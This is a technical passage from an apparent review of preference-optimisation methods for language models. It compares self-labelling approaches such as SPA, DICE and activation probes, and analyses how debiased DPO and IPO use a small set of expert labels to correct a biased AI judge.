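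Here h_θ and h_ref are the logits of the policy and the reference policy, and λ is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so combining them adds almost no computation. Kim and colleagues present the result as an approximation of a more strongly aligned model that is better at identifying wrong labels.

One can work out what the extrapolation does to a pair's margin m. The new probabilities need a normalising factor Z_i at each token i, which gives

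$$\tilde m = (1+\lambda)\,m - \beta\Big(\sum_{i\in y_w}\log Z_i - \sum_{i\in y_l}\log Z_i\Big)$$

The factor 1 + λ scales all margins equally, so only the terms in brackets can change which tenth is lowest. Each log Z_i is zero or positive and grows with the difference between policy and reference at that token, so the sums tend to be larger for longer answers. The extrapolation will therefore tend to mark pairs with a long winner and a short loser as doubtful, which may be useful but is not the same as judging the answers better.

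### What 2,000 seed labels achieved

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. Kim and colleagues took 2,000 of these pairs, or 3.3%, as the seed set. From the rest, they kept only the prompts and used 8,000 in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
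|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.58% | 4.72% | 901 |
| After the seed set | 9.03% | 7.68% | 1,802 |
| After round 1 | 11.88% | 12.95% | 2,150 |
| After round 2 | 16.23% | 19.94% | 2,749 |
| After round 3 | 15.39% | 21.13% | not reported |
| DPO on all the UltraFeedback labels | 11.75% | 10.03% | 1,552 |

SPA finished well ahead of the model trained on all the labels, but that model trained once on answers from other models, while SPA trained for three rounds on its own. Shen and colleagues found that this switch alone improves the result. A fairer test keeps the loop and changes only the judge. Without softened labels, SPA reached 14.41% after three rounds, compared with 11.87% with PairRM as the judge and 9.28% with a prompted judge. PairRM had learned from about 500,000 pairs, including UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it stayed frozen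 while the policy's answers moved away from PairRM's training data. They point out that the gap between the two methods was small after the first round and large after the second.

Softening the labels raised the final length-controlled rate from 14.41% to 14.70%, and adding the extrapolation raised it to 15.39%. Most of the gain over the seed-trained model therefore came from labelling fresh answers without correction. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten, adding the extrapolation lowered the score from 7.09 to 6.94.

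In the paper's tables, the length-controlled win rate falls from 16.23% to 15.39% in the third round while the raw win rate rises by more than a point, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the length-controlled rate improves consistently. Both results come from the same seed set, since the scores before self-labelling match. According to an appendix, other models were also stopped after two rounds because improvement had appeared only up to the second. The fall is too small to prove that the third round did harm, because SPA scored 13.77%, 16.23% and 16.38% after two rounds with three different random seed sets. But the third round used more than half of all the new prompts and brought no measurable gain once length was controlled.

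By then, answers had roughly tripled in length, even though Kim and colleagues capped the training answers at 300 tokens to limit this. Length also explains much of the result on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through general fine-tuning. Self-labelling after the seed raised its raw win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but raised its length-controlled rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%.

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the seed set and ran two rounds with each size:

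| Seed pairs | Share of UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate after the seed | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 | 0.8% | 7.85% | 10.36% |
| about 1,000 | 1.7% | 7.68% | 12.36% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 9.03% | 16.23% |
| about 6,000 | 10% | 11.37% | 18.52% |

Seeds of 500 and 1,000 pairs barely changed the model on their own, but self-labelling added 2.5 and 4.7 points. With seeds of 2,000 and 6,000 pairs, it added about 7. The gain from going beyond 2,000 pairs probably looks smaller than it is, because the 2,000-pair figure comes from one of the better draws. With the average of the three draws, 15.46%, increasing the seed from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs adds about 3 points, as does increasing it from 2,000 to 6,000.

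One run without a seed set used an instruction-tuned Mistral model as π₀ and the untuned base model as π_init. Its length-controlled rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%. The judge scored answers by what instruction tuning had changed, so it had some outside information but no preference labels collected for the purpose. The gain was smaller than in the run with a seed set, which suggests that the seed contributes something that general tuning does not, although the two runs started from different models.

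### Labels from GPT-4

Kim and colleagues describe their seed as human-annotated and call its labels gold, but the labels come from UltraFeedback, whose ratings were generated by GPT-4. The full title of *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes the data as "Scaled AI Feedback". The 2,000 seed labels are therefore stand-ins for expert labels, and imperfect ones. On benchmarks of human preferences, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that people preferred in about 67% of pairs on average. That figure also reflects the reward model's own mistakes and disagreements among the human labellers, so it does not measure the error rate of GPT-4's labels.

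The evaluator on AlpacaEval is also a version of GPT-4. SPA may therefore have trained the policy towards GPT-4's preferences and then been scored by a closely related model. If GPT-4 overrates some kind of answer, the policy can learn that bias from the seed labels, and the bias will raise its score. The experiment supports the claim that 2,000 labels can move a 7-billion-parameter model a long way towards one consistent labeller's preferences. The same number of expert labels could achieve less, because experts may disagree with each other more than GPT-4 disagrees with itself, and they may want things that the model has seen less often.

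### Replaying the seed in every round

A developer can also keep the seed pairs in the training data, as *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* does in a method called DICE. DICE judges answers by the implicit reward from the previous round's model, so the seed pairs would otherwise stop contributing directly. In each round, the policy generates 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers mix the resulting pairs with some from a fixed sample of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. An equal mix did best of the five proportions they tried over two rounds.

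The starting models had already trained on all of UltraFeedback, so DICE tests replay with a large set of GPT-4 labels. Its judge was still strongly biased towards longer responses. The winners it picked were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, although winners and losers in UltraFeedback have nearly equal lengths. A judge can evidently have a bias that is absent from its seed set.

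DICE counters this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every character, choosing the amount so that winners and losers have about the same average length. In the first round, with a Zephyr model that began at a length-controlled win rate of 12.69%, the two remedies had these effects:

| | No replay | Half the pairs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 13.32% | 15.92% |
| Length penalty | 18.88% | 19.03% |

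Without replay, the length penalty added 5.6 points. Replay added 2.6 points without the penalty and almost nothing with it. Replay alone did not shorten the answers, which averaged 2,600 characters with it and 2,570 without. Tuning the penalty required no expert labels, but it assumes that experts do not care about length. A similar penalty did not help in SPA, where it shortened the answers by about a tenth but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. These comparisons also cover too few rounds to show whether replay slows drift later, and DICE reports no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

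Replaying only old pairs can be worse than replaying none. When the researchers trained Zephyr for further rounds on the UltraFeedback sample alone, its length-controlled rate rose to 13.40% in the first round, then dropped to 4.96%. They suspect overfitting and stale data. Llama 3 did not collapse this way, but the risk should be greater with a seed set of a few hundred pairs, because the model would see each pair far more often.

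*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) replays the original pairs selectively. Before each later round, it computes the policy's margin on every original pair, keeps the pairs with the highest margins and adds self-labelled pairs chosen in the same way. The aim is to avoid ambiguous pairs and incidental features such as length, which makes sense if the original labels are noisy. With trustworthy expert labels, however, the rule tends to discard the pairs on which the experts would correct the policy, because a pair gets a low or negative margin when the policy disagrees with its label.

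### Self-labelling over a fixed pool of answers

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, applied self-labelling to a separate reward model. They trained it on 15% of a dataset's labels, used it to score the remaining pairs and kept those on which it was confident. At first, these were pairs in which it gave one answer a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other a probability below 0.45. They retrained the reward model on these pairs, added newly selected ones in each loop, and later switched to selecting pairs by the difference between the two scores.

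HH-RLHF, one of their datasets with human labels, is a collection of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. A Llama 3 8B reward model trained on 15% of its labels agreed with 56.9% of held-out labels. Self-labelling raised this to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% that the same model reached with all the labels. The average gain over all models and datasets was 7.9 points. The first loop added the most, 4.5 points on average, while the second added the least and reduced agreement in one case.

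The result is more encouraging than SPA's in one respect, because it measures agreement with people's choices. But the seed was not small. Kim and colleagues count about 161,000 HH-RLHF pairs in PairRM's training data, and 15% of that would be about 24,000 labels. Huang and colleagues also used the same set of answers throughout. They trained a policy only after the reward model was finished, and did not generate new answers and repeat the loop, citing the computation required. Their reward model therefore always labelled answers from the same source as its seed, whereas in iterative preference optimisation the answers come from a policy that changes each round.

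They also offer a proof that the reward model's accuracy never falls. It assumes that the confident labels are right more than half the time in every loop, which is too weak to support the conclusion. If a reward model is right on 70% of pairs and its confident labels are right on only 55%, retraining on them could easily make it worse. A confident bias towards padded answers could make a judge's confident labels less accurate than its labels overall.

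### Five hundred human labels and a linear probe

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start from a much smaller seed set of 500 labelled pairs. They run these pairs through a language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally before producing an output, from layers near the middle. They then fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to estimate whether an answer is the preferred one. They use the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and train the policy on those labels in a single round.

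On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with 58% to 62% of the human labels. That is not much better than chance, but the labels are noisy, since annotators reportedly agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. Prompted judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all scored within three points of 50%. The largest agreed with 71% of the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, which suggests that a model can reproduce GPT-4's preferences more easily than people's.

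Galatolo and Beloucif trained five policies with DPO on HH-RLHF. Four did better when the probe was used to extend 500 human labels to more data than when the same 500 were used directly. Against the probe with 500 labels, direct use of 1,000 labels still lost in four of five cases, while direct use of 2,500 won in all five. Using the probe with 500 labels was therefore worth roughly two to five times as many labels used directly. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged these comparisons.

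Galatolo and Beloucif also asked four people to compare about 250 pairs of answers. In both DPO comparisons, policies trained on probe labels lost by about three to one to policies trained on 50,000 human labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, the people preferred the probe-trained Llama 3B policy in 76% of comparisons and the one trained on human labels in 19%. The automated judge favoured the opposite policy, giving the probe-trained one 34% wins and 45% losses, and also rated it below the model from before preference training. The DPO results are the safer guide because the human and automated IPO results conflict, although Galatolo and Beloucif say that the two agree in direction throughout.

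Their analysis of PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, is relevant to experts with unusual preferences. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in a pretrained Llama model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the preference-trained version. If rounds of self-labelling have a similar effect, a developer should fit the probe to the model before the first round and keep using that model for labelling.

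### Answers that the seed never contained

SPA's judge trains on the policy's recent answers, and Kim and colleagues see this as its advantage over a frozen reward model. But the judge itself labels those answers, so retraining can make it more familiar with a new kind of answer without giving it any information about whether experts like that kind of answer.

Suppose that one in a thousand answers in the seed set cites a source that does not exist. If answers are paired at random, about 0.2% of pairs contain exactly one such answer, which is four pairs in a seed set of 2,000. Suppose also that the judge scores citations highly, so the policy learns to produce them, and by the third round a fifth of its answers cite invented sources. About 32% of the new pairs, or 9,600 of 30,000, then contain exactly one such answer. The judge labels all 9,600 with only four relevant expert labels to guide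 it, or perhaps none if the experts never checked the citations.

Replaying the seed would only present the same four pairs again, and a probe fitted to the seed would have only those four examples to learn from. Softening the least confident labels would help if the judge were unsure, but after two rounds of learning to reward citations it is likely to be confident. The judge might still get these pairs right by generalising from other seed labels, such as those that favour accurate answers, and SPA's gains in the first two rounds suggest that this often works. However, the developer cannot tell from the seed alone whether such generalisation has worked in a given round.

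Measuring a judge's accuracy requires labels on the policy's current answers. The DICE paper reports one such check, using GPT-4o's labels in place of experts'. On 500 pairs of answers from the policy in the first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Kim and colleagues report no comparable figure for SPA's judge in any round, so its accuracy on the 30,000 pairs of the third round is unknown.

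## Correcting the training loss with a random expert-labelled sample

A developer can check how a judge performs on the policy's current answers by having experts also label a few hundred pairs drawn at random from the current round. The developer can then measure the judge's average error on these pairs, called the calibration set, and subtract that error from anything computed with the model labels, including the training loss.

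### Subtracting the judge's average error

In another invented example about padding, a judge labels 10,000 pairs, each with one padded and one plain answer, and prefers the padded answer in 60% of them. On another 500 such pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the judge prefers the padded answer 61% of the time and experts prefer it 47% of the time. The judge therefore favours padding by about 14 percentage points more than experts do. Subtracting 14 from 60 gives 46%, which turns a clear preference for padding into a slight preference against it. In the earlier padding example, where the developer mixed expert labels into the training data, experts had to label two thirds of the pairs to get such a reversal.

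Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Write f for a model label and Y for an expert label, each equal to 1 if the padded answer wins and 0 if it loses. With N pairs that have only a model label (marked with a tilde) and n calibration pairs, the corrected average is

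$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(f_i - Y_i)$$

The second average estimates the error in the first, so the result is right on average however bad the judge is. This holds if the calibration pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs and the judge did not train on them. Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator.

A single estimate can still be far off. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

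$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where σ² stands for a variance. The difference f − Y is 0 when judge and expert agree and +1 or −1 when they disagree, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 25% of pairs, that is 0.25 − 0.14², or 0.23, and the standard error comes to 2.2 points. The 500 expert labels alone also have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 10,000 model labels have added nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 50.3%, and the developer can't quite rule out that experts like padding.

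If the judge disagrees with the experts on 10% of pairs and has a bias of 5 points, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Reaching that precision from expert labels alone would take about 1,100 of them.

Many judges have disagreement rates close to 25%, the level at which the gain disappears. Yuan and colleagues' judges disagreed with human rankings on 18% to 35% of pairs. One remedy is to give the model labels less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies their contribution by λ, where λ = 0 removes the judge's labels and λ = 1 gives the formula above. In the example with 25% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.5, which reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points.

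*PPI++* describes the tuned estimate as "essentially never worse" than either extreme. This claim applies to large samples, and a developer with few expert labels has to estimate λ from those same labels. *No Free Lunch* examines the claim for finite samples. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* warns that, in model evaluation, using automatic judges can in practice require more real data than ignoring them.

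When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to scientific data, the reduction in the number of trusted measurements needed varied widely. A study of protein structure needed 316 instead of 799 to establish its result, but one of gene expression needed 764 instead of 900. In every application, treating the predictions as measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

### Debiased DPO

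The DPO loss is also an average over pairs, so a developer can correct it in the same way. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call the result Debiased DPO. Let ℓ(π; z) be the DPO loss of policy π on a pair with label z, and write ẑ for a model label and z for an expert label. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

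The first average covers the model-labelled pairs and the second covers the calibration set. The bracket is zero when judge and expert agree, so those calibration pairs have no effect. When they disagree, the formula subtracts the loss under the judge's label and adds the loss under the expert's label. With 500 calibration pairs, 10,000 model-labelled pairs and all weights equal to one, each disagreement counts 20 times as much as a model-labelled pair.

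The weights w are for calibration answers that came from a different policy than the model-labelled ones. If π_old wrote the calibration answers and π_now wrote the others, the weight of a calibration pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Each calibration pair's weight is a density ratio: the probability that the newer policy generates the pair, divided by the probability under the older policy, π_old. A pair that the newer policy would generate twice as often counts double, so the weighted calibration set resembles a sample from the newer policy. If the same policy generated all the answers, every weight is one. If the calibration pairs come from a public dataset whose source model is unknown, the developer has to estimate π_old first.

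For any policy fixed in advance, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that expert labels on every pair would give. But training uses the expert labels in the calibration set to select the policy, so the selected policy's corrected loss may be low partly because of chance errors in that set. The confidence intervals of Angelopoulos and colleagues cover convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and training a language model is not convex.

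The 25% threshold carries over approximately. At the start of training all margins are zero, so an expert label used directly pushes the policy by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the mean square of these pushes is 0.25. In the correction, a calibration pair pushes the policy by 0 if the expert and model labels agree and by 1 if they differ, so the mean square is the disagreement rate. If that rate is above 25%, the correction is noisier at first than ordinary DPO on the expert labels alone.

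### What the error bound depends on

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one:

$$\text{lost reward} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\nu\,v}{n}} + \|\hat w - w\|\,\sqrt{\nu}\right)$$

Here v measures the flexibility of the policy class, ν is the disagreement rate, β is the constant from the DPO loss, and ε is a lower bound on the density ratios and on the reference policy's probabilities. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

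The first term is the chance error from having only N model-labelled pairs. Model labels are cheap, so a developer can make it small.

The second term is the chance error from having only n expert labels, and a good judge reduces it. At a disagreement rate of 10%, it is as small as it would be with ten times as many expert labels and no judge. The two terms are equal when n = νN, which is 2,500 expert labels for 10,000 model-labelled pairs and 25% disagreement. With 500 expert labels, the second term is more than twice as large as the first, and labelling more pairs with the judge would not reduce it.

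The third term comes from errors in the estimated weights. It contains neither n nor N, so extra labels do not shrink it unless they improve the weights. It is zero if the developer knows both policies or if a single policy generated all the answers.

The rate at which the judge and expert disagree is a poor guide to the harm from the judge's uncorrected labels, but a much better guide after the correction. This is because subtracting the average error removes the bias in expectation, and the remaining random error depends mainly on how often the two disagree.

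The bound overstates the judge's contribution because part of the benefit of a low ν comes from the experts' consistency. If experts prefer one answer of a pair only 70% of the time, even an ideal judge will disagree with an expert's label on that pair 30% of the time. So ν can be low only if the experts are consistent, and a policy also learns faster from consistent labels without a judge.

The bound's numerical value is also useless. The bound assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a probability of at least ε, but the answers in the DPO example at the start had log-probabilities of about −60, so 1/ε is larger than 10²⁵. Only the way the terms depend on n, N and ν is informative.

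### Debiased IPO and doubly robust estimation

Unlike DPO, IPO does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the reference policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. Xia and colleagues also correct this objective at each training step, in a method they call Debiased IPO.

1. The current policy writes one answer to each of a batch of prompts, and the reference policy writes two.
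2. The judge estimates how likely the policy's answer is to beat each of the others, and the average gives a first estimate of the objective.
3. On the calibration set, the method computes the difference between model and expert labels, weighted by how likely the current policy and the reference policy would be to write those answers.
4. It subtracts this estimated bias and updates the policy.

The formula behind this comes from statistical work on missing data. Let g(y, y′) be the judge's probability that y is better than y′. For one calibration pair, the estimate is

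$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(y,y')\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\omega\,\big(z - g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

$$\omega = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)-\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)}$$

All probabilities are conditional on the prompt. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right if either the judge's probabilities or the weights are right. If the judge's probabilities match the experts' preferences, z − g averages to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second term averages to exactly the judge's error and corrects for it. A lasting error remains only when both are wrong. It is proportional to the product of the two errors, so two errors of 0.1 would leave one of about 0.01, apart from constants.

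Debiased DPO has a weaker form of the same property. The last term of its bound is also zero if either the judge or the weights are perfect, but it contains the square root of the disagreement rate, which is 0.32 when that rate is 10%.

Xia and colleagues also prove that Debiased IPO eventually estimates the objective more precisely than human labels alone and, with far more model labels than human ones, as precisely as possible. The proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, which is not true of a judge that always overrates padded responses. With correct weights, the method would still remove that bias on average, but the proof no longer shows that it would beat training on expert labels alone.

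### Results with flipped labels and a weak judge

Xia and colleagues tested Debiased DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts, and answering single questions from users. They started with complete sets of labels and flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a judge. They then restored the true labels on a random 20% of pairs, which served as the calibration set.

The true labels for summaries and dialogue were human labels from public datasets. For the film reviews, they came from a language model, GPT-4o mini, instead of people. A separate dialogue test used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in place of experts and a 1.7-billion-parameter one as the judge. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs.

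| Task | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | Ordinary DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, flipped labels | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, flipped labels | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates. A sentiment classifier compared the film reviews with reviews the model wrote before preference training, and GPT-4o mini compared the summaries and the first set of dialogue answers with reference answers. The larger Qwen model, whose labels were treated as the true ones, also judged the answers in the last test. For the summaries and dialogue, the table gives results at a low sampling temperature, which makes the answers less random. At higher temperatures, Debiased DPO slightly beat training on all true labels in the two tests with flipped human labels,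 probably by chance, since Debiased DPO had less information.

Xia and colleagues call their flipped labels biased, but in this report's terms random flips are random error, which is the easier kind to correct. After they restored a fifth of the labels, about 32% of the mixed set was still wrong, which weakens a 90% preference to 64% without reversing it. A smaller β or rDPO, the loss that needs only the flip rate, might have recovered part of the lost effect. The experiment did not require a method that can detect which kind of answer a judge favours.

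The correction worked less well on the weak judge's real mistakes than on flipped labels. It recovered about 60% of the difference between mixed and all-true labels with the weak judge, compared with 77% to 92% with flipped labels, although the disagreement rates were similar (38% and 40%). The two dialogue tests also differed in their answers and evaluators, so the kind of error may not be the only reason.

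Xia and colleagues compare their method only with DPO on the mixed labels and on the all-true labels. A comparison with DPO on the restored fifth alone would have helped to interpret all four results. Disagreement of about 40% is well above the 25% threshold, so the expert labels might have done as well without the judge. There were also many expert labels, about 5,000 in the film-review task if each of the 25,000 training examples supplied one pair. The calibration pairs came from the same source as the rest, so all true density ratios were one, and the tests of Debiased DPO did not require the weights to correct for any difference between the two sets.

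Debiased IPO needs the weights because its policy writes new answers during training. With language models standing in for people, it raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4% on film reviews and from 66.2% to 71.7% on summaries. Training with all true labels gave 96.4% and 85.3%, respectively. A simpler version of IPO, which trains on fixed pairs without any correction, reached 73.1% on the summaries, slightly more than Debiased IPO. Adding a second term computed only from the calibration set's true labels raised Debiased IPO's win rate to 77.6%. Like λ in *PPI++*, this term reduces the judge's influence relative to the experts'. It also enlarges the objective relative to the penalty, which may account for some of the extra gain.

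### A comparison with expert labels alone

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same loss to text-to-image diffusion models. Their experiments include the comparison missing for language models. From 5,000 image pairs with human labels, they kept the labels of 1,250 and had other models label the remaining 3,750. They chose the 1,250 at random, so they needed no density-ratio weights.

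Of the two outside judges tested, Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing. The scores below are for two image models, SD1.5 and SDXL, and come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
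|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels only | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Human and Qwen labels, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| Human and CLIP labels, corrected loss | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| Human and Qwen labels, corrected loss | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

For SDXL, the results match the theory's prediction. With Qwen's labels, the corrected loss did nearly as well as using four times as many human labels, but it gained nothing from CLIP's. Repeating the tests with 15 random seeds changed the scores by only about 0.01, so random variation in the sampled images is unlikely to explain the improvement of 0.26.

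SD1.5's improvement is harder to explain, because labels no better than guesses improved it almost as much as Qwen's did. Something about the corrected training other than the information in the labels must have helped, such as the extra images or the stronger influence of the human-labelled pairs. On a second dataset, the corrected loss with Qwen's labels beat the 1,250 human labels by only 0.05 and 0.07.

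Pham and colleagues also compared real mistakes with random ones. They replaced Qwen's labels for SD1.5 with true labels and flipped 20% of them at random, which kept the error rate about the same. The corrected loss's score fell from 21.91 to 21.72, and ordinary DPO's from 21.71 to 21.49. Random mistakes therefore did more harm than real ones, contrary to what the padding example would suggest. This is probably because a competent judge errs mostly on close pairs, where either label is acceptable, while random flips also reverse the clear cases. A judge that is biased on clear cases could still do more harm than random flips.

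More model labels did not help much. With about 1,200 human labels, Pham and colleagues raised the number of model-labelled pairs for SD1.5 from about 3,000 to 98,000. Ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 pairs and then fell to 21.69, while the score with the corrected loss stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. This fits the bound of Xia and colleagues. At 20% disagreement, the error from 1,200 expert labels exceeds the error from the model-labelled pairs once there are more than about 6,000 such pairs.

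### A loss without a lower limit

A weakness of the corrected loss follows from its formula. Take a calibration pair on which judge and expert differ, and let m be the margin of the expert's winner over the expert's loser. Under the expert label the DPO loss is −log σ(m), and under the model label it is −log σ(−m). The correction adds the first and subtracts the second:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = \log\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(m)} = \log e^{-m} = -m$$

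The pair thus adds −w·m/n to the total loss. This term is linear in the margin m, so its gradient with respect to the margin stays the same however large the margin becomes. The ordinary DPO loss never falls below zero and flattens out as the margin grows, so a pair that the policy has already learned contributes almost no gradient.

A policy flexible enough to raise the margin on this pair alone can lower the loss without limit. Suppose 125 of 500 calibration pairs are disagreements and all weights are one. Raising their margins to 10 subtracts 2.5 from the loss, and raising them to 20 subtracts 5, while the whole DPO loss was only 0.69 before training. A policy could therefore reach a very low loss by memorising 125 pairs, without learning anything general about what experts prefer.

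Counting the calibration pairs in the first average as well, as DeDPO does, slows the fall but does not stop it. Pham and colleagues show that their loss equals an ordinary DPO loss with a changed target on each human-labelled pair:

$$\text{target} = \hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

When people label a quarter of the pairs, the factor is 4. If the model label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3. The policy's preference σ(m) lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot reach either target. Over many similar pairs, however, the targets average to the share of people who prefer the first answer. The method therefore works if the policy learns what many pairs have in common, such as padding, before it memorises individual pairs.

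Xia and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming that rewards are bounded, and Pham and colleagues do so by assuming that margins are bounded. Neither paper's results show any sign of a collapse, but both used more than a thousand expert labels and fairly short training. Memorising would be easier with a few hundred labels and many passes over them. A developer could stop training early or cap the margin in the correction term, though some of the bias would then be only partly corrected. The developer cannot use the calibration set to decide when to stop, because the loss on it keeps falling, and would need an audit set whose labels are not used in training.

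### Why expert labels age

Xia and colleagues ran Debiased DPO for a single round on a fixed dataset. In later rounds of iterative training, the policy no longer writes the kind of answers in the first calibration set. The density ratios can in principle compensate for this, but they quickly become extreme for long answers.

Suppose the current policy gives each token of an old answer a log-probability only 0.01 higher, on average, than the policy that wrote it. Over 300 tokens this adds up to 3, so the answer's density ratio is e³, or about 20. If the same is true of the other answer, the pair has a weight of about 400. A pair whose tokens became less likely by the same amount has a weight of about 1/400. A few pairs then determine almost all of the correction. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, 500 labels give an estimate about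 as precise as nine equally weighted labels would.

Debiased IPO limits the damage by clipping the weights to a fixed range. Its theory assumes that the true weights already lie in this range. When they do not, clipping reduces the influence of the pairs that most resemble the policy's current answers, and some of the judge's bias returns. Weighting cannot help with kinds of answers that are missing from the old sample. In the earlier example of invented citations, the seed set had only four relevant pairs, while a fresh random sample of 500 pairs from the third round would include about 160.

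Old labels also lose their value if the judge was trained on them. Pham and colleagues point this out for self-training, in which the policy supplies the model labels. A judge trained on the calibration pairs tends to agree with the experts on those pairs, so the estimated error shrinks towards zero even though the judge still makes mistakes on other pairs. In their self-training tests on the first dataset, the corrected loss beat ordinary DPO by only 0.05 for SD1.5 and 0.02 for SDXL. One could train the judge on half of the expert labels and use the other half for the correction, but they report that in practice this makes both the judge and the correction considerably worse when labels are scarce.

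This difficulty is common in iterative preference optimisation because the judge is often the previous round's policy. If the expert labels helped to train that policy, they can no longer measure its errors as a judge. Having experts label a fresh random sample in each round avoids the problem and makes all the density ratios equal to 1.

Drawing a fresh sample each round also makes chance errors accumulate more slowly. In the padding example with β = 1 and a reference policy that the developer replaces every round, a standard error of 2.2 points corresponds to about 0.09 in the log-odds of padding. With 500 new expert labels each round, the errors are independent and partly cancel, so the typical total after three rounds is 0.15. If the developer reuses the first 500 labels, the same error is added three times and the typical total is 0.27, even if no weights are extreme. Both totals are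 small compared with the error from uncorrected model labels, which would move the log-odds roughly 1.8 away from what the experts want over three rounds. The larger risk in reusing the labels is that extreme weights, or a judge that has already trained on those labels, will spoil the correction itself.

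## Calibrating the judge against expert labels

Debiased DPO corrects the average loss but leaves every model label unchanged. A developer can also use the calibration set to correct the judge's scores before they become labels. The correction can then differ from pair to pair, and training can use an ordinary loss that is bounded below, but the developer has to guess which features of an answer mislead the judge.

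### Calibration and accuracy

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often experts prefer each answer. When it gives answers a 70% chance of being better than the alternative, experts should prefer those answers 70% of the time.

Suppose a judge picks the experts' choice in 800 of 1,000 pairs but always gives its pick a 95% chance of being right. It is fairly accurate but overconfident. Replacing 95% with 80% would calibrate it without changing any of its picks. This affects training because, under Bradley–Terry, 95% corresponds to a reward difference of 2.94 and 80% to only 1.39. A judge that gives both answers in every pair a 50% chance is also calibrated if the answers come in random order, but its probabilities don't show which answer experts would prefer.

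The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the judge's log-odds by one constant. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.129 to 0.083. Agreement with the reference labels stayed at 80.7%.

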